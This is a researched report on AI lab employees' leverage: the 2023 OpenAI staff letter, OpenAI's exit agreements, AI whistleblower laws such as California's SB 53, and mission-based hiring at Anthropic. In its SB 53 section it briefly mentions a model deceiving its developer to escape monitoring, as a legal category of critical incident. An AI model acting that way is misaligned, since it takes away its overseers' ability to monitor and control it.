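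More than 500 people had signed the letter by late morning in New York. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put the number at 738 by 5:10 p.m., and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of the day. Field puts the eventual total at more than 750. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), but the later counts are so high that a few false names would make no difference.

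The directors held out for another day. Late on Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. The staff had demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo stayed on, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

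### Why the threat worked

About 5 percent of Alphabet's workforce signed the Maven letter, and managers could assume that most of the signers would stay. At OpenAI, all but 23 employees had signed the staff letter by Monday night. Even if the directors assumed that half the signers would stay, they could still expect to lose hundreds of people.

The signers also had job offers elsewhere. Microsoft's offer covered all of them. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the full pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. He extended the offer to employees on US visas.

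The staff would have needed more than new jobs to continue their research, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which a group of researchers cannot simply buy after resigning. Microsoft had the chips and already sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Nadella promised Altman's team "the resources needed for their success". Few groups of objectors could expect such an offer. People who leave a lab over a military contract, for example, need an employer that has enough computing power, wants to hire all of them and has no similar contract.

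OpenAI's board had little to bargain with. If the staff had left, it would have kept the existing models, but it needed engineers to run them and researchers to build better ones before competitors did. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, warned that OpenAI might be unable to meet its obligations to Microsoft if Altman's supporters left. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

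In the earlier model, the expected loss from departures, L, had come close to the value of the whole company, which investors put at $86 billion. But the directors were not trying to protect that value. In the letter, staff accused them of telling executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that Toner had said something to that effect, even more directly. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

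Microsoft's offer probably put the most pressure on directors who thought this way. If the staff had scattered, OpenAI's collapse might at least have slowed the technology that worried the board. If they had all moved to Microsoft, OpenAI would still have collapsed, but they would have continued much the same research at a company with no nonprofit board above it, beyond the directors' influence.

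### Who organized it

OpenAI's senior managers supported the employees from the start, and Murati was the first to sign the letter. Field describes court exhibits that include 78 text messages between Murati and Altman, sent between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the letter, so he was involved in deciding when to send a letter meant to reinstate him. Early on Monday, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board seemed close to resigning because Sutskever had signed "our petition".

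Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. She did not say how she knew, and her claim is weaker evidence than the texts. Investors certainly wanted the same outcome, since they stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

Unlike the Maven protesters, who had to oppose their managers, OpenAI's signers agreed with theirs, so the employees who declined to sign had reason to worry about their careers. Toner later said that employees "were really afraid of what might happen to them" if they opposed Altman, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She is not a neutral witness, because the letter led to her losing her board seat. But some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. Neither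 account shows how many people signed against their will.

The directors also came under pressure. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

### Why people signed

Many employees were loyal to Altman, who had led OpenAI during its rise. Others saw no good reason for the dismissal, because the board had not given them one. Even Nadella could not get clear answers from the directors. He testified in 2026 that the board's handling of it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", Courthouse News reported.

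Some of the most prominent signers had serious doubts about Altman. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo to the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and had considered removing him for at least a year. At the trial, Sutskever said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. In her deposition, she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Yet she backed his return because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle.news' summary of her testimony, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Toner told the court that Murati had waited to see which way the wind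 would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy and on preparing for more advanced AI, signed out of concern for safety. She told the jury that she had expected the staff to end up at Microsoft if Altman did not return, and that she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety than OpenAI did. All these explanations came two or more years later, from people with reputations to protect. Still, they show why the 747 signatures cannot all be read as votes of confidence in Altman, since people who distrusted him could sign because the alternative looked worse.

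### Shares and collective threats

The crisis also threatened a pending sale of employees' shares. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for sales that the company arranged. The investment firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Thrive had not yet paid. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead without Altman".

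OpenAI salaries typically started at $300,000, and share packages were worth about $2 million over four years, according to a summary by Best of AI. Microsoft had promised to match this, but only verbally, and some employees doubted that it would. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reported that staff had little enthusiasm for Microsoft, which they saw as slow and bureaucratic. One former employee called the threat to go there a bluff. These accounts all come from the same Business Insider article, based on what current and former employees said, so they count as one piece of evidence.

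Many of the employees who signed may have been bluffing, but the directors had no safe way to find out. If the board refused the letter's demands, the share sale would probably collapse even if no one moved to Microsoft, and employees would then have less reason to stay.

Employees who own shares can risk very little or a great deal of money by threatening to quit together, depending on the company's condition. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares, half of them not yet earned. If the company is about to collapse, the shares will soon be worthless, so the employee risks almost nothing by threatening to quit, and keeps $2 million if the threat saves the company. If the company is healthy and the employee objects to a military contract, quitting would forfeit the $1 million of unearned shares. Getting the contract cancelled might also cost the employee money, if losing the customer lowers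 the share price. Leaving OpenAI could cost more, because exit agreements exposed in 2024 put even shares that people had already earned at risk.

Employees who own shares therefore tend to act together when defending the company's value, and to disagree about protests that would reduce it. Once they have sold shares, they can better afford to resign on principle, though they may also have less reason to care what the company does next.

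None of this proves that the staff signed the letter out of greed. Sutskever estimated in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He testified that losing his shares had not worried him in November 2023, and he had turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI. For most signers, loyalty, fear of collapse and money were all reasons to sign, so it is impossible to tell from the signatures which mattered most.

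### Staff against the safety board

The OpenAI letter seriously weakens the hope, common among people who worry about AI companies, that employees will stop their managers from doing something reckless. The board was the one body that could dismiss the chief executive for the sake of the mission, even at the investors' expense, and when it tried to, the staff defeated it. Employees can use their leverage for whatever they want, including a higher share price.

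The opposing view is that the board failed through its own mistakes and the staff saved the company. Good evidence supports much of this. The directors told the public almost nothing about their reasons, and SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* noted at the time that they had not explained themselves inside the company either. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not checked Murati's information with the other people his memo named, and he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, which in effect meant guessing that L was close to zero.

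Sutskever explained the secrecy by saying he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. That might justify keeping the plan from staff until Friday, but it does not explain why the board gave them no examples over the weekend, when it most needed their support and was asking these 770 people to risk their jobs and savings on trust.

On this reading, the staff never chose profit over safety, because nobody gave them that choice. The board had complained about Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, not about a particular danger. An outside law firm investigated and concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish a report of the firm's findings, so outsiders cannot judge how well they support that conclusion.

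The staff probably prevented a collapse, or at least a move to Microsoft. But their own threat to leave had made a collapse likely, so preventing it is weak evidence that they were right about Altman. It is also doubtful whether the outcome improved safety. Campbell testified that OpenAI later closed both of its long-term safety teams, and that about half of her own team left rather than take another job there. Nobody can know whether the same people would have fared better inside Microsoft.

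In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit mission (Goldman 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They could no longer withhold their work, so they needed a court to act for them. The court never resolved their complaint, because in May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI on the ground that Musk had sued too late.

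OpenAI's staff had no formal power over the board, so they had to threaten to destroy the company. Employees at Anthropic may not need to make such a threat if their special class of stock does let them and the founders overrule Anthropic's trustees.

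## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on whistleblowing, 2024–2026

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. These terms discouraged criticism from former employees, who can normally speak more freely than current ones. After the terms became public, some current and former staff campaigned for a right to warn about AI risks. California has since passed a law that protects certain AI employees who report dangers, and the European Union has opened a reporting channel. A bill in the US Congress would protect more people, but it has not passed.

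### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Equity "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years of work. Technology workers generally assume that a company can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back last year's salary.

In May 2024, Vox published an OpenAI separation letter that told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The exit papers included a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and people who signed could not even admit that the agreement existed, according to reporting by Vox's Kelsey Piper, reproduced in Willison (2024). On paper, this meant employees had to stay silent to keep equity they already owned. Current staff could not object to the terms because nobody who had signed could tell them.

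In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign the exit papers. When one employee asked for two more weeks, the company replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book". An employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Most people signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat. It would exclude him from the share sales it arranged for staff, leaving him with shares he could not sell. The company's incorporation documents also allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

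### Exposure and retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He wanted to retain his "ability to criticize the company in the future". On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, that the equity he had given up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI.

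Piper's first story appeared on 17 May. Altman apologized the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained the incorporation documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023. His signature does not prove that his denial was false, since executives do sign papers they have not read closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose signature was on the separation letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI had not told the people affected during that time.

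Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees. People whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticizing them remained bound.

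OpenAI gave way six days after the first story, whereas Google had taken about three months over Maven. OpenAI had little to lose by dropping its threat to cancel equity, and nothing if it had never carried the threat out. Keeping the threat would have frightened off recruits who expected to be paid mainly in shares. Kokotajlo needed no petition or coalition to refuse, but he had to be willing to lose most of his savings.

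AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Vox noted that the company had not promised to let its critics take part in future share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Anthropic's standard severance agreements also had non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had begun removing them on 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

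### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left OpenAI, signed by name. The four signers who still worked there stayed anonymous. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

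The signers wanted companies to commit to four principles:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risks, and never to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization;
- to let staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
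- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would judge whether the other processes had failed, and a mistaken disclosure could help a competitor or an attacker. The signers conceded part of this by agreeing that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it before going public.

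OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. By January 2026 it was still the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, according to AIWI. In an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, only Anthropic received full marks for stating that confidentiality agreements cannot block reports about safety. Meta and xAI scored zero. All of these policies are voluntary, and a company can withdraw them, as Google withdrew its pledge on weapons.

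### Why breaking a safety policy could be legal

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but many cover only reports of lawbreaking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, pointed out that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and still break no law. An employee who reported this might have had no protection. The signers of the June 2024 letter had already complained that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

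OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few employees who had refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023. He said that he sent the board a memo about poor security and that the company then looked for a reason to fire him. OpenAI cited a leak of information as its reason. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, which summarizes his account, warns that it is only his side. Even if his account is entirely true, poor security is not in itself a crime.

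Staff can also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which forbids companies to obstruct reports to it. In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had obstructed such reports, and no outcome has become public. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, as Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains. However, the SEC is mainly concerned with fraud against investors, so it takes an interest in a dangerous model only if the company has misled them. Under its current chairman, it had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026.

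Lawmakers can close the gap by protecting reports of serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. They can also make it illegal for a company to break its own safety policy, and California has done both.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If it does not, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

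The act's special protections apply to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include an injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Contractors are not covered. An earlier version of the bill included them, but a California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the amendments.

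A covered employee can report a violation of the act's transparency rules, including a breach of the framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof.

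An employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. The act does not protect an employee who goes to the press.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and ask the court for an immediate order against it, which stays in force during any appeal. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to how they were treated. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than in most civil cases, that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

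In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objected that SB 53 covers too few people, sets the threshold of harm too high and does not spell out back pay or damages. The criticism of the remedies is sound. The threshold of 50 casualties matters less than Luskin suggests, because it applies only to reports of danger, and an employee can report a violation of the company's published framework without predicting any deaths. California's older whistleblower law still protects everyone else who reports lawbreaking. Violating a published framework is now illegal, so an engineer outside the safety team can report it too.

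The threshold is a serious obstacle for employees who warn of a danger that the company's framework doesn't cover. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Either way, harm to children from a chatbot is not one of the incidents that SB 53 lists. Her warnings would probably have qualified for protection only if the launch also broke the company's framework or another law.

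The act gives even less help to staff who object to military work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin objected to this too, pointing out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still injured people. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a government customer could narrow the protections through the terms it negotiates. Disclosures about classified work come under separate rules.

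### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It went to the Senate's labour committee and was still there in July 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to amend it.

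The bill would cover every current or former employee of an AI company, and independent contractors. It would protect reports that a company had broken federal law in connection with AI, or had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could report to a manager, the US attorney general, a regulator, the police or any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay and damages, and the company could not force the case into private arbitration. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) compares these terms with good practice elsewhere.

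Gitau and colleagues support the bill but think its wording about an appropriate response would undermine it. An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The wording does give companies a reason to fix problems they hear about. But because the bill does not define "appropriately", employees would have to speak up before knowing whether they were protected.

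The bill's treatment of pay is another weak point, because it does not specify whether back pay includes unvested equity. The median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of that is equity. If a court doubled only the cash half, the employee would receive about $557,000 for each lost year, which would replace the original pay but leave nothing extra to deter the company.

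AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that a company can also retaliate through an employee's visa sponsorship, but the bill does not mention immigration status. The bill also would not clearly protect staff at outside organizations that test a lab's models, although they may be the first to see that the lab has misreported the results.

In October 2026, three House members introduced a separate bill to protect whistleblowers at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

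### The European Union, New York and Illinois

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool that lets anyone anonymously report a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act to its AI Office (Cleary Gottlieb, *Whistleblowing in Focus*). The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

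For its first nine months, the tool offered confidentiality but no general protection against retaliation. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about the AI Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff. They need reasonable grounds for a report, and AIWI tells insiders that they do not need definite proof. An employer that dismisses them has to show that it did so for a reason other than the report. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act.

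The directive takes effect through national laws, so it protects people who work in Europe the most. An employee in San Francisco can use the tool but may not be able to challenge being fired in a European court. AIWI notes that US-based staff who report to the AI Office may have some protection under the SEC's programme, but this requires a separate procedure.

New York and Illinois have AI safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both states also have general whistleblower laws that already go further than most. Since 2022 in New York and 2025 in Illinois, these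 laws have protected employees who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law and the danger threatens fewer than 50 people.

### A worked example

Suppose a large California lab promises in its published framework to test every new frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. A researcher on the safety team learns that the lab has released a model without the test. Without the results, she does not know whether the model is dangerous.

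SB 53 protects her well here. Her job makes her a covered employee, and the lab has broken its own framework, which is a violation whether or not the model is dangerous. The federal bill covers more people but would protect her less, because skipping the test breaks a state law and the bill counts only violations of federal law. She would instead have to argue that the untested model was a substantial and specific danger and that the lab had not responded appropriately. The table shows how much her protection depends on whom she tells.

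| Whom she tells | SB 53 | Federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected only if she can show the danger and the poor response |
| California's attorney general | Protected | Not clearly covered |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Protected only if she can show the danger and the poor response |
| A newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

If she worked in the lab's Paris office, she could report to the AI Office, but only if she believed the lab had broken the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Failing to run a test for biological weapons might well breach that duty. Breaking the lab's promise would not itself be the offence, though the promise would be evidence. In New York she could report the release to a public body as a danger to public health if she had reasonable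 grounds to think it was one.

Small changes to the facts would weaken her position in California. If the promise appeared only in an internal plan, breaking it would not violate SB 53, although falsely claiming in public that the lab had run the test might. The lab might also have dropped the test from its framework just before the release, since the act gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. If training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations, the framework would not have to cover it, so she would need to show a catastrophic danger instead.

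If her report succeeded, the lab would be fined at most $1 million for the violation, a trivial sum for a company with billions in revenue. It would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general.

### Use of the protections so far

As of December 2026, nobody is known to have used SB 53's whistleblower protections or the EU's protections for reports about the AI Act. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, the AI Office keeps the reports it receives confidential, and a company that settles a dispute quietly has no reason to announce it.

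Staff may also doubt that a report would achieve anything. According to AIWI's *Publications*, no respondent in a survey of employees at leading AI labs was confident that government would understand their concerns or act on them. AIWI campaigns for stronger protections, and the people who answer its surveys may be unusually worried. Still, better protection against retaliation will not persuade someone to report a concern if they expect the regulator to ignore it.

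*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that programmes work better when they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously. SB 53 and the EU rules offer protection and anonymity but no reward. For an engineer with $2 million in shares, a reward would have to be very large to make up for the risk.

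From 1 January 2027 California's attorney general must publish an annual report on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymized, aggregate information, such as totals, so it may show that people are using the law without showing what they reported.

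## Hiring and keeping staff on a mission at Anthropic

Anthropic recruits people partly by promising that their work will help make advanced AI safe. Some of the company's supporters think this promise binds it, because employees who joined to work on safety would leave if management abandoned that goal. In the earlier model, hiring on a mission would raise L, the expected loss from departures, for any decision that breaks the mission. The argument is plausible, but as of December 2026 no staff protest or wave of resignations is known to have made Anthropic reverse a decision.

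### The founders' exit from OpenAI

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, resigned over the company's approach to safety and started Anthropic in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the group felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

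In Hirschman's terms, Amodei had given up on voice. He later said, according to Eastern Eye, that arguing endlessly with another organization's vision was "incredibly unproductive". OpenAI lost senior researchers but kept building larger models, and it released ChatGPT in 2022.

The founders' exit had more effect outside OpenAI, because it created a rival that safety-minded researchers could join. Amodei has also argued that Anthropic's example helps employees elsewhere. According to The Decoder, he said that publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models, "gave those people permission" to argue for similar rules at their own companies. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish comparable policies within months.

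### Screening for belief

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many were also effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good and considers AI one of the most neglected risks. Because Anthropic hired from such a small group, it had little need to test whether candidates believed in the mission.

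Every candidate now has a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues have nominated to conduct it. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) describes an interviewer asking an applicant how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions, so other candidates remember a milder version about safety and lost revenue. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews since its first day, but two former employees told Axios that the stock question was added later.

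One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum about employers, that they had honestly answered no and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". That story is now public, and *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. A well-prepared candidate can therefore give the expected answer whether or not it is true. The question probably screens out people who dislike the mission or won't make the effort to pretend, but it can't reliably identify those who would give up a fortune for the mission.

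Dario Amodei seems to share this doubt. A source told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. In February 2026 he said he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time keeping the company's culture good (Fortune, 2026). This is some evidence for the binding claim, since a chief executive would not spend so much time on culture if he thought he could easily replace disillusioned staff.

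Growth makes his task harder. Anthropic had about 950 employees in November 2024, up from roughly 300 less than a year earlier, according to Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors. Amodei said then that the company had deliberately slowed its hiring to maintain quality. It still grew to 2,500 people by February 2026 and more than 5,000 by that November, so at least half the staff had joined in the previous nine months. Many of them do ordinary commercial work. In August 2026, Fore found, Anthropic was advertising about 90 jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering.

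### Who stays, and who measured it

The most quoted retention figure is 80 percent, from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that this is the share of people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. The equivalent figures were 78 percent for Google DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta.

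These numbers only weakly support the binding claim. Contrary Research's growth figures imply that Anthropic had only about 190 employees in 2022, so the group SignalFire followed was small. Among 200 people, the two-point lead over DeepMind would amount to four employees. DeepMind belongs to a large advertising company and kept nearly the same share of its staff, which suggests that good pay and interesting research can hold people without a mission like Anthropic's. SignalFire also found in *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) that Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon set the standard for keeping top engineers.

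SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It said this was partly to be expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. A later article that SignalFire wrote with an Anthropic manager, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), gave offer acceptance rates of 88 percent for technical jobs and 95 percent for sales and related jobs. These rates presumably came from Anthropic, since outsiders cannot normally see which offers people turn down. The higher rate for sales jobs is odd if the safety mission is the main attraction.

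SignalFire published its retention figures in May 2025. Retention faced a much harder test that summer, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered researchers at other companies signing bonuses reported at up to $100 million to join Meta's Superintelligence Lab. At least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. Amodei gave no numbers for Anthropic, but said that "a lot fewer people from Anthropic" had gone, relative to other companies, and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Fortune, 2025).

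Anthropic did not raise individual salaries to match outside offers. Amodei told all staff in a message that it would not "compromise our compensation principles" for people who had such offers, according to Shibu (2025) in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*. He argued that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which could not be bought. Wccftech reported that Benjamin Mann, another co-founder, said he could not blame anyone who accepted an offer.

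Some of the people who refused $100 million probably did so because they believed in the mission, but Anthropic's shares were also rising fast. Investors had valued the company at about $61 billion earlier in 2025, and it was close to raising money at $170 billion when Amodei described the refusals. After it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, its value settled nearer to $1 trillion. Shares worth $10 million at the $170 billion valuation would be worth almost $60 million at $1 trillion, ignoring newly issued shares. Nobody knew in 2025 that this would happen, but employees who expected it had a financial reason to stay as well as a moral one. Anthropic kept these employees while it was both keeping to its mission and growing richer, so the refusals don't show what staff would do if it abandoned the mission.

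### Decisions that might have driven staff away

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, for work classified up to secret. Anthropic had already relaxed its rules to let some agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance. People outside the company criticised the deal, but no staff petition or resignation over it became public, and Anthropic went ahead.

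Google's employees had protested a contract that was nominally less sensitive than Anthropic's. One difference is that Google hid its part in Maven, whereas Anthropic announced and defended its partnership. Anthropic's leaders had also long argued that democracies should lead in AI, so people who objected to any military work had reason not to join.

The next test was Anthropic's plan to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which Amodei described to staff in a message that WIRED published in July 2025. A year earlier the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. Amodei conceded that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought Anthropic needed the region's capital to stay at the frontier, and he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a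 business on.

Someone leaked the message, perhaps in protest, but the motive is unknown. No employee is known to have resigned over it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead the $30 billion round of February 2026. Amodei said that month that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible" (Fortune, 2026).

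The most direct test came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, beginning in September 2023, the company would delay training or releasing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards for the model's dangers. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

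Critics called this a broken promise and said that people had made career decisions based on the old policy. If so, that is the kind of reliance the binding claim needs. One of the people behind the revision replied that he had seen few specific examples and had always expected a new kind of policy to change greatly. Other employees also defended the revision, arguing that the original plan had depended on governments turning such policies into law, which they had not done.

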